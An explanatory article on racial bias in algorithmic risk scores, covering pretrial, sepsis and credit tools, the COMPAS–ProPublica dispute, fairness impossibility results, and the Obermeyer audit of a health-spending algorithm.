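# Racial bias in algorithmic risk scores: how it arises apart from real differences in base rates, how it is measured, and what it does to trust

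## What does a risk score predict, and what is a base rate?

A risk score is a number from a statistical model that expresses a person's estimated chance of some outcome, or sometimes the outcome's estimated size. Judges consider these scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, hospitals use them to find patients who are becoming dangerously ill, and lenders use them to predict who will fall behind on a debt. Some employers and welfare offices also use them. In the United States, average scores often differ between racial groups. Researchers, vendors and advocates have argued about what the differences mean since 2016, when the news outlet ProPublica published an investigation of a court tool named COMPAS. A gap may come from a real difference in how often the outcome occurs, from inaccurate records, or from errors a model makes even with accurate records, and the scores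 alone don't show which.

### Courts, hospitals, lenders

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool for the period between arrest and trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, and courts run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, an initiative that trains courts to use the tool. The PSA uses nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six items on past convictions, missed hearings and incarceration. Software converts these into points, which produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions. The judge can depart from the table.

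A widely used model from the records-software company Epic Systems estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. They set the alert threshold at each site so that it caught 60% of the cases. Depending on the site, between 13% and 26% of the patients above the threshold turned out to have sepsis.

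The lending example is VantageScore 4.0, a credit score from 300 to 850, where higher is better. It predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 or more days behind on any account within two years. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records and found an average 2020 score of 719 for White people and 621 for Black people. Lenders typically class scores above 660 as "prime" and scores of 600 or below as "subprime", so the average for White people is prime and the average for Black people is closer to subprime, a difference that matters for getting a loan.

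### From old records to a decision

Developers build systems like these from records of old cases. APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* reports that the PSA's developers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and could use about half. In the rest, either the data were incomplete or the court had kept the defendant in jail, where they had no chance to skip a hearing. Statisticians call the second problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for people who received one kind of decision.

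The developers take two things from each usable case: features, which are the facts known at the time of the decision, and a label, which is the recorded outcome. They train a model by choosing weights for the features so that the scores fit the labels in the old cases as closely as possible. They then apply those weights to people whose outcomes are not yet known. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defines the true risk for a person with features *x* as *r*(*x*) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), the chance of the outcome (*Y* = 1) among people with those features. The score *s*(*x*) is meant to approximate this risk, and sometimes does so only loosely.

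An institution turns risk scores into decisions by setting a threshold *t* and treating everyone with *s*(*x*) ≥ *t* as high risk. (Credit scores run the other way, with lower scores meaning higher risk.) Where to set the threshold depends on which mistakes people consider worse, and data can't settle that. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), a law review article on prediction in criminal justice, describes a pilot project in Philadelphia whose stakeholders judged missing a new domestic-violence arrest ten times worse than wrongly predicting one. The statisticians therefore built the tool to accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss.

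### The outcome and the record of it

A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the PSA's developers had data on arrests. Crime is the true outcome here, meaning what the decision-maker cares about whether or not anyone records it, and arrest is the label. The two differ because police never make an arrest for most crimes, and some of the arrests they do make are mistaken. Crime and arrest are easily confused, even in APPR's own materials. The readiness guide expands the abbreviation NCA as "new criminal activity", while the page on how the tool works expands it as "new criminal arrest", which is the accurate term.

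A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. This true base rate can differ from the recorded base rate, which is the share of members with the label.

The sepsis study shows how hard it can be to infer how common a condition is from how often it is recorded. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis as organ failure together with a suspected infection, and counted an infection as suspected if a doctor had ordered a culture of body fluid and the patient had received antibiotics. The label therefore depends partly on what doctors did. In the study, 4.2% of White patients' visits and 2.1% of Black patients' visits met the definition, and the White rate was higher in all four health systems. These figures are consistent with two explanations. Sepsis may really have been rarer among the Black patients at these hospitals, which could happen if they were younger, since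 sepsis rates were higher in older patients. Or doctors may have been slower to order cultures and antibiotics for Black patients, in which case the label missed more of their sepsis.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model scores 1,000 people, and the outcome occurs for 200 of them, a base rate of 20%. The threshold puts 250 people in the high-risk group, and the outcome occurs for 120 of those 250.

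| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 120 | 130 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 670 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those for whom the outcome does not occur (130 of 800, or 16.25%). The false negative rate is the share of people not flagged among those for whom it does occur (80 of 200, or 40%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs (120 of 250, or 48%).

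Most confusion about these figures comes from their different denominators. The 130 people wrongly flagged are 16.25% of those without the outcome and 52% of those flagged. A critic who says the flag is wrong more often than right and a vendor who says it flags only about one in six people without the outcome can therefore both be quoting the table correctly. Which figure matters depends partly on what follows from a flag. In the textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness*, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani suggest looking first at false positives when the consequence is a punishment such as jail, and at false negatives when it is help such as a food subsidy.

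Analysts fill in this table from labels, so faulty labels distort its figures. Suppose 40 of the 800 people in the right-hand column did have the outcome but nobody recorded it, and the model had flagged 30 of them. Correcting the labels raises the base rate to 24%, lowers the false positive rate to about 13% and the false negative rate to 37.5%, and raises the positive predictive value to 60%, even though the model and its flags are unchanged.

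Calibration is measured on the scores themselves, without a threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group. For example, among loan applicants with an estimated 10% chance of default, Black and White applicants would default at similar rates. VantageScore is not calibrated by race in Bakker and colleagues' data. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, so the score understates the difference between the groups. The company behind the score had earlier reported no such problem, but it had guessed people's race from their ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the guessing. They also note a study of mortgage applicants that found no miscalibration, so the problem may not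 extend to every part of the market.

Passing the test would not show that a score is unbiased either. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants by neighborhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and White applicants within each neighborhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy people who live in neighborhoods with high default rates.

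### Where a racial gap can come from

Mayson gives two kinds of explanation for a racial gap in predictions: an actual difference in how often the event happened in the past, and distortion in the data or the predictive process. Distortion can be further divided into errors in the records and errors in prediction, which require different evidence to detect and different repairs. A gap in scores can then come from a real difference in true base rates, a recorded base rate that misstates the true one, or prediction errors that do not depend on any base rate.

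Debt is a fairly clear case of a real difference. In Bakker and colleagues' data, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report by age 30. Credit files record missed payments, which are what lenders care about, so the label is close to the true outcome. A real difference is not necessarily innate. Mayson insists on this for crime, where she attributes any difference in rates to segregation and unequal opportunity. The causes can also be hard to identify. Bakker and colleagues found that income and wealth account for at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in late payment.

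Marijuana arrests are a misleading record of marijuana use. Mayson notes that Black and White Americans use the drug at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. A model trained on those arrests might predict arrests very well, but it would give Black people higher scores without any difference in use. This is called label bias, a systematic gap between the label (here, arrest) and the true outcome (drug use). A health-care algorithm that used medical spending to measure need had the same flaw.

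Prediction errors can arise even when the labels are sound. Rodolfa and colleagues give the example of software that matches people across databases but handles multi-part surnames inconsistently, so it loses track of Hispanic people's records more often. Such errors can also favor a minority. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans from an online lending platform. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that the platform had charged Black borrowers too little for the risk. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same features, also without race, and found that the substitute underestimated Black borrowers' risk. They had to infer race from names and places, so the exact size of the difference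 is uncertain.

A single system can combine a real difference in base rates, uneven recording and model error. Imagine two groups with true base rates of 20% and 24%. The authorities record half of the outcomes in the first group and three-quarters in the second, giving recorded rates of 10% and 18%. The model then overestimates the second group's recorded rate, so the average scores are 10% and 20%. Of the ten-point gap in scores, four points reflect the real difference, uneven recording added four, and the model added two. An auditor with the scores and labels could easily find the model's two points, but would need evidence about the outcome from outside the records to split the other eight.

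### Why leaving out race is not enough

Many developers keep race out of their models, but the scores can still differ by race. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation, which originally developed the PSA, writes in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that the tool "does not rely on factors such as race, ethnicity, or geography". Credit bureaus are not allowed to use race, income, address or age, yet the average VantageScore differs by 98 points between White and Black people.

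The gap survives because other inputs carry information about race. Address is a familiar example. The Federal Reserve noted in a 2007 study of credit scoring that the racial makeup of a person's census tract can approximate that person's race. Inputs can also reveal race in combination, even when no single one does. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure how much the inputs reveal by training a second model to predict the protected trait from all the remaining inputs. In experiments on seven datasets, they also removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed their favorable labels to unfavorable ones, then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less damage than the field had assumed. Wrong labels combined with inputs that revealed group membership did much more, which makes sense, since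 a model needs some information about the group in its inputs to reproduce an error specific to that group.

Removing race from a model can create an error. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that three past arrests were a serious warning for a White man but meant little for a Black man, because police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. A model without race has to treat the two records alike, so it overestimates the Black man's risk relative to the White man's. In the loan audit, by contrast, leaving out race favored Black borrowers. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and gender to the model would correct the miscalibration but would violate fair-lending law.

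### Three meanings of "bias"

That conflict is hard to describe without distinguishing several meanings of "bias." *Statistical* bias is systematic error, for example from unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) separates it from *societal* bias, a moral judgment about the world the data describe, which can apply even when the data are accurate.

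US courts have read the fair-lending statutes as prohibiting both disparate treatment (intentionally basing a decision on a protected trait) and disparate impact (using a seemingly neutral practice that produces unjustified differences between groups). The model for disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most Black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance, and the company's motive did not affect the ruling. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

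A score can therefore be unlawful or unjust even if it has no statistical error, and a score with errors can still be lawful. Below, "bias" on its own means a systematic statistical error that differs by race. "Discrimination" refers to the legal question, and "unfair" or "unjust" to the moral one.

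## How are racial differences in error measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016, ProPublica reported that the tool's mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it (now called Equivant), replied that a given score meant much the same thing for Black and White defendants. Both claims were correct. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool can't meet both standards when the groups' recorded rearrest rates differ.

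### The audit in Broward County

According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that announced the findings, COMPAS scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The company that makes COMPAS does not publish its formula. The article compared a Black woman rated high risk, who had no new charges two years later, with a White man rated low risk, who was by then serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

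ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters tested whether such mistakes followed a pattern. They used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, since judges there mainly use the tool to decide on pretrial release. They then matched names and birth dates to court and jail records and looked for a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. After dropping people with less than two years of records, they had 7,214 defendants.

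The recidivism score runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Counting errors requires a yes-or-no prediction, so the reporters treated every score of 5 or more as "higher risk". They based this on Northpointe's guide, which says supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
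|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Total** | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45%. For White defendants, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for White defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS gave a low score to 48% of White defendants and 28% of Black defendants. A separate COMPAS score for violent crime had the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants.

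Black defendants in the data had longer criminal records on average, so the reporters also checked whether that explained their higher scores. They adjusted for prior crimes, age, gender and whether the person was later arrested again. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score.

### Northpointe's defense

Northpointe argued that the useful measure was how often people with a given score had a new arrest, because a judge sees the score without knowing the outcome. The groups differed little on that measure. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants had a new arrest, so the rating was, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Northpointe dismissed the false positive and false negative rates as having no practical use to people working in criminal justice. It called the gap in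 them "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* attributes the finding of bias to badly specified models and misused error terms.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, researchers from outside the company, made a fuller case that September in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They used ProPublica's data to test the scores for calibration, the standard psychologists use for educational tests, by comparing the share of people with a new arrest at each level of risk.

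| COMPAS level | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The remaining differences are small and suggest that the scores slightly understate Black defendants' chance of arrest. A statistical model that predicted arrest from the score, age and gender did not improve significantly when the researchers added race. When they paired a defendant who was rearrested with one who was not, COMPAS had given the rearrested defendant the higher score in 69% of White pairs and 70% of Black pairs. Calibration was less even across races for violent crime. Among people with a high violence score, 38% of White and 47% of Black defendants had a violent arrest, although the researchers again found no significant effect of race after accounting for the score.

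Flores and colleagues' other objections to the audit vary in strength. They wrote that Northpointe had designed the recidivism score for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair complaint, but mostly against Broward County, which used the score on those defendants. They also objected to merging the medium and high levels. But when they recalculated the errors, the false positive rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for White defendants with the levels merged, and 14% and 5% when only "high" scores counted. The stricter definition lowered both rates but raised the ratio between them from about two to almost three. They had a stronger objection to ProPublica's claim that a high score raised the odds of arrest less for Black defendants than for White ones. That claim rested on a result that fell just short of the usual cutoff for statistical significance,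 in a sample of over 10,000 people.

### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica accepted that the scores were about equally predictive for both groups. It objected that this was how things looked to judges, who are the software's customers, and that they looked different to defendants. COMPAS had rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk, although 51% had a new arrest. It had rated 35% of White defendants higher risk, although 39% had one. The most common mistake about a Black defendant was therefore a false alarm, and about a White defendant a miss. (A tool need not flag exactly as many people as will have an arrest, since that depends on where the threshold sits. But this was the threshold that the company's own guidance suggested.)

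The 45% and 23% are the shares of Black and White defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. The reporters' reply mistakenly describes them as the shares of higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black and 41% of White defendants had no new arrest, which is Northpointe's point.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* contains a similar mistake, which helps show why the two sides could not agree. The reporters calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flags with a higher score, divided by the share of people without one whom it flags. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants. They concluded that a flagged White defendant is more likely to have a new arrest than a flagged Black defendant, but their own table shows the opposite,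 with 59% for White defendants and 63% for Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag changes the odds of a new arrest, and those odds differed between the groups before scoring. For White defendants, they were 966 to 1,488, or about 0.65. Multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, which is a 59% chance. For Black defendants, the odds started at 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, a 63% chance. The flag was less informative for Black defendants, but those flagged were still slightly more likely to have a new arrest than flagged White defendants because their odds were higher to begin with.

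The rearrest rate in ProPublica's two-year data is too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces this to a mistake with the cutoff for screening dates, which left too large a share of people with new arrests in the data. Correcting the mistake lowers the rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. This changes the predictive values, because they depend on the share of people who were rearrested. It barely changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people without a new arrest, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only from people with one, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

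### Chouldechova's identity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses one equation to show how a group's recorded base rate (*p*), positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) constrain each other.

Take a group of *N* people. The outcome occurs for *pN* of them and does not occur for the other (1 − *p*)*N*. A tool that flags people as high risk then produces

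true positives = (1 − FNR) × *pN*

false positives = FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*.

For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so a PPV of 60% means two false positives for every three true positives. Dividing the second line by the first must give the same ratio:

[FPR × (1 − *p*)] / [(1 − FNR) × *p*] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

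Developers have some influence over a tool's PPV and error rates, but the base rate depends on the population. Suppose two groups have the rearrest rates in ProPublica's data, 51% and 39%. Suppose also that a tool has a PPV of 60% in both groups and misses 35% of the people who are rearrested in each. These figures determine each group's false positive rate.

With a base rate of 51%: (0.51/0.49) × (0.40/0.60) × 0.65 ≈ 45%

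With a base rate of 39%: (0.39/0.61) × (0.40/0.60) × 0.65 ≈ 28%

Out of 1,000 people in the group with the higher base rate, 510 have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags about 332 of them. It wrongly flags two people for every three it flags correctly, so it also flags about 221 of the 490 people with no new arrest, or 45%. Out of 1,000 people in the other group, it correctly flags about 254 and wrongly flags about 169 of the 610 with no new arrest, or 28%. The false positive rate is higher in the first group because the higher base rate leads to more false alarms and leaves fewer people without a new arrest.

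The actual gap in false positive rates in Broward County was larger than this, at 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, because the false negative rates also differed. Among defendants with a new arrest, COMPAS had labeled 72% of the Black defendants and 52% of the White defendants high risk. When PPV is similar, correctly labeling more people high risk also means wrongly labeling more. Chouldechova checked every threshold from 1 to 10. The predictive values were about equal at thresholds of 5 or higher, but the error rates were unequal at every threshold, so the argument over which one ProPublica should have used could not have resolved the disagreement.

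A developer could equalize the false positive rates by letting another measure differ between the groups. If COMPAS had lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level while keeping the predictive values equal, it would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%. A developer could instead let the predictive values differ, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

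Psychologists who study tests had noticed this problem much earlier. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) quotes a 1976 paper by Hunter and Schmidt, who observed that two definitions of a fair test, roughly calibration and equal false positive rates, "almost invariably conflict." The recent literature had largely overlooked this earlier work.

### The same conflict without a threshold

Chouldechova's identity concerns a tool that sorts people into two classes. COMPAS has ten scores, and Flores and colleagues had complained about collapsing them. A second result covers scores of any kind. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set out three conditions that a score might have to meet to be fair to two groups:

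- **Calibration within groups.** Among the people in each group with a score of, say, 30%, the outcome occurs for 30%.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People for whom the outcome does not occur have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People for whom the outcome does occur have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores without a threshold. They are appealing because without them, people who behave the same way get different scores on average, depending on their group. Calibration is also appealing, because without it a judge who knew about the problem would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

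The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

The proof is short. Call a group's base rate *p*, the average score of people without the outcome *x*, and the average score of people with it *y*. Calibration makes the average score in the whole group equal to *p*, because at every score the predicted and actual frequencies match. The group's average is also a mixture of *x* and *y*:

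(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, each group has its own line relating *x* to *y*, and the two lines cross only where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Prediction is perfect at that point, because everyone without the outcome has a score of 0% and everyone with it has a score of 100%. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same line and can share any point on it. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then meet all three conditions, but it would be useless to a judge.

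In Broward County, the base rate of new arrests was 51% in one group and 39% in the other. If a calibrated score averages 60% in both groups for people with a new arrest, it must average about 42% for people without one in the first group and about 26% in the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a judge who estimates risks by intuition would not remove the conflict.

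### One threshold, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel think equal error rates were never a good standard of fairness. They judge fairness by whether people with the same risk get the same treatment, so they don't see these results as a painful choice between two kinds of fairness, as many people do.

They weigh the cost of detaining someone, *c*, against the value of preventing a crime, *b*. Detaining a person whose risk is *r* prevents a crime with probability *r*, so detention is worthwhile when *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, or when *r* is above *c*/*b*. If preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs, the threshold is 50%. If *c* and *b* are the same for everyone, so is the threshold. A lower threshold for one group would mean detaining some of its members while releasing equally risky members of the other.

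Using the same threshold for everyone still produces different error rates across groups. In an example with three groups of 1,000 people, everyone's risk is known exactly, and everyone with a risk above 50% is flagged.

| Group | Members and their risk | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 at 20%, 500 at 60% | 40% | 33% | 25% | 60% |
| B | 750 at 20%, 250 at 60% | 30% | 14% | 50% | 60% |
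| C | 500 at 10%, 500 at 70% | 40% | 25% | 12.5% | 70% |

Groups A and B contain the same two kinds of people in different proportions. In both groups, people with a 60% risk are flagged and people with a 20% risk are not, yet A's false positive rate is more than twice B's. Group C has the same base rate as A, but its error rates still differ from A's because its members' risks are further apart. Equal base rates therefore make equal error rates possible but don't guarantee them.

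Error rates can differ between groups even when a decision-maker applies the same standard to both, a problem economists call *inframarginality*. The standard is revealed by how the decision-maker treats people just above or just below the threshold. But an error rate averages over everyone, including the many people far from the threshold who would be treated the same under a wide range of standards. When the spread of risk differs between groups, that average differs too.

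Realistic scores can also produce unequal error rates when base rates differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score applied with a single threshold of 50% to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, respectively, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. As with COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. The positive predictive values are 73.1% and 68.5%, so even perfect calibration does not guarantee that a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Equalizing the false positive rates would require lowering the threshold to about 30% for the group with the lower base rate. People in that group with a risk between about 30% and 50% would then be flagged, while people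 in the other group with the same risk would not.

The gap also arises without any hidden use of race. COMPAS does not take race as an input, and some commentators took its unequal error rates as a sign that it had found a substitute. Long's counterexample is a tool that estimates whether people are over six feet tall from stride length alone. A given stride length predicts the same chance of being that tall for men and women. The tool will still wrongly flag a larger share of men under six feet than of women under six feet, because more men are tall.

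Inframarginality weakens Northpointe's evidence as well as ProPublica's, because a PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold. This is a known weakness of the "outcome test", in which analysts look for discrimination by comparing how decisions turn out for each group. The economist Gary Becker proposed the test, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) counts it among the most popular methods in the field. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example in which the test gives the wrong answer. Police search "blue" drivers whose chance of carrying something illegal is above 25%, but "red" drivers only above 30%, so they are harsher on blue drivers. However, guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group than in the red, so police search a smaller share of blue drivers and find something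 more often. An analyst who had only the search rates and success rates would conclude that police were harsher on red drivers.

Comparing outcomes score by score, as Flores and colleagues did, gets closer to the margin, so it is better evidence that COMPAS rated equally risky Black and White defendants alike, at least if risk means the risk of arrest. It isn't conclusive either, as the example of the bank that scored applicants by neighborhood showed. Corbett-Davies and Goel add the extreme case of a score equal to one minus the true risk, which would pass the test even though it ranks everyone backwards.

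### The person wrongly flagged

The single-threshold argument doesn't help the 805 Black defendants in Broward County whom COMPAS rated higher risk but who were not arrested again. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's. The law professor Danielle Citron added that the point of due process is to prevent false accusations.

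Chouldechova worked out how much harm the gap can do. Suppose a court gives everyone rated high risk a penalty of *t*max and everyone else a penalty of *t*min. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and White defendants is then

(*t*max − *t*min) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for White defendants).

If the choice were between a year in jail and none, the audit's rates would mean that, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than White defendants. Calibration does not appear in the formula and cannot reduce the difference.

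The worse records of the wrongly flagged Black defendants explain part of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The gap also appeared among people with few or no prior offenses.

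Long, a philosopher, accepts that the harm is real but denies that unequal false positive rates make it unfair. His example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course with the same rubric. Every paper deserves an A or a B, and when the teacher gives a B, that grade is correct 80% of the time in both sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs, of which 2 are mistakes, so 10% of the students who deserved an A got a B. In Section 2, 10 papers deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 20 Bs, of which 4 are mistakes, so 40% of the students who deserved an A got a B. A student in Section 2 with an undeserved B complains that he was four times as likely to be misgraded because of his section. Long thinks the student can object to the mistake but not to the effect of his section, because the same paper, graded with the same rubric, would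 have done no better in Section 1.

This seems right about the grades but is less convincing about defendants. Being in Section 2 did not affect how anyone's paper looked, but in a group with a higher base rate, more of the people who will not reoffend have the features that a score penalizes because they share them with people who will. Whether that is fair depends on where the features came from. If a man's record is longer because police stopped him more often, he can object to more than happening to resemble people who reoffend. But his objection is then to the record, and a false positive rate can't show whether he is right.

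Long also accepts more of ProPublica's concern than his conclusion suggests. He agrees that people can object to a tool that is less accurate than it could be, since it exposes them to needless mistakes. He also agrees that detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities than to White ones, and that this could justify a higher threshold for Black defendants. The justification, however, would be the harm done by each mistake rather than the gap in error rates. He points out that if courts gave money to people at high risk of arrest instead of detaining them, equalizing false positive rates would require making it harder for Black defendants to get the money.

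Rodolfa and colleagues' advice to look first at false positives when a flag leads to punishment is still useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the same advice for detention, but recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets against a single threshold. When a court detains people based on a score, the false positive rates are worth publishing even if nobody tries to equalize them, because they show how often people in each group are detained by mistake, although they don't show whether the court held the two groups to different standards.

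### Errors measured against what?

All of these calculations treat the recorded label as true. Both sides in Broward County counted defendants with no new arrest as not having reoffended, and the algebra works for any yes-or-no record, accurate or not. Chouldechova warns about this at the end of her paper, citing FBI figures that police had solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people counted as false positives therefore probably did commit a crime that nobody connected to them. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the recorded rates of 51% and 39% misstate the difference in reoffending, and the error rates and calibration results are distorted too. The two groups could even reoffend at the same rate. The theorems would then allow a score that met every condition when measured against actual crime, but nobody could build or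 recognize it from arrest records alone.

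## How can a score predict its target accurately and still be racially biased?

Hospital records show both how ill a patient was and how much the care cost, whereas arrest records can't show how many crimes the police missed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used both kinds of hospital data in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* to test a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the developers had used spending as a proxy for medical need.

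### The algorithm and the audit

Many US hospitals and insurers run high-risk care management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the US each year.

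The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All of them had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the results. The algorithm used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help them.

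Obermeyer and colleagues had more information than outside auditors usually get. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and could link these to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

### Equal spending, unequal illness

At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 a year in costs and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore close to calibrated for spending, and an auditor who checked them only against spending would have found little wrong.

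However, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure difference implies a 7.6% higher death rate and the HbA1c difference a 30% higher one.

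The two results are linked because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. The health system spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

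To see how much the gap affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without it. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the next pair was equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what a new algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a model has to predict, and only exchanged patients across racial lines.

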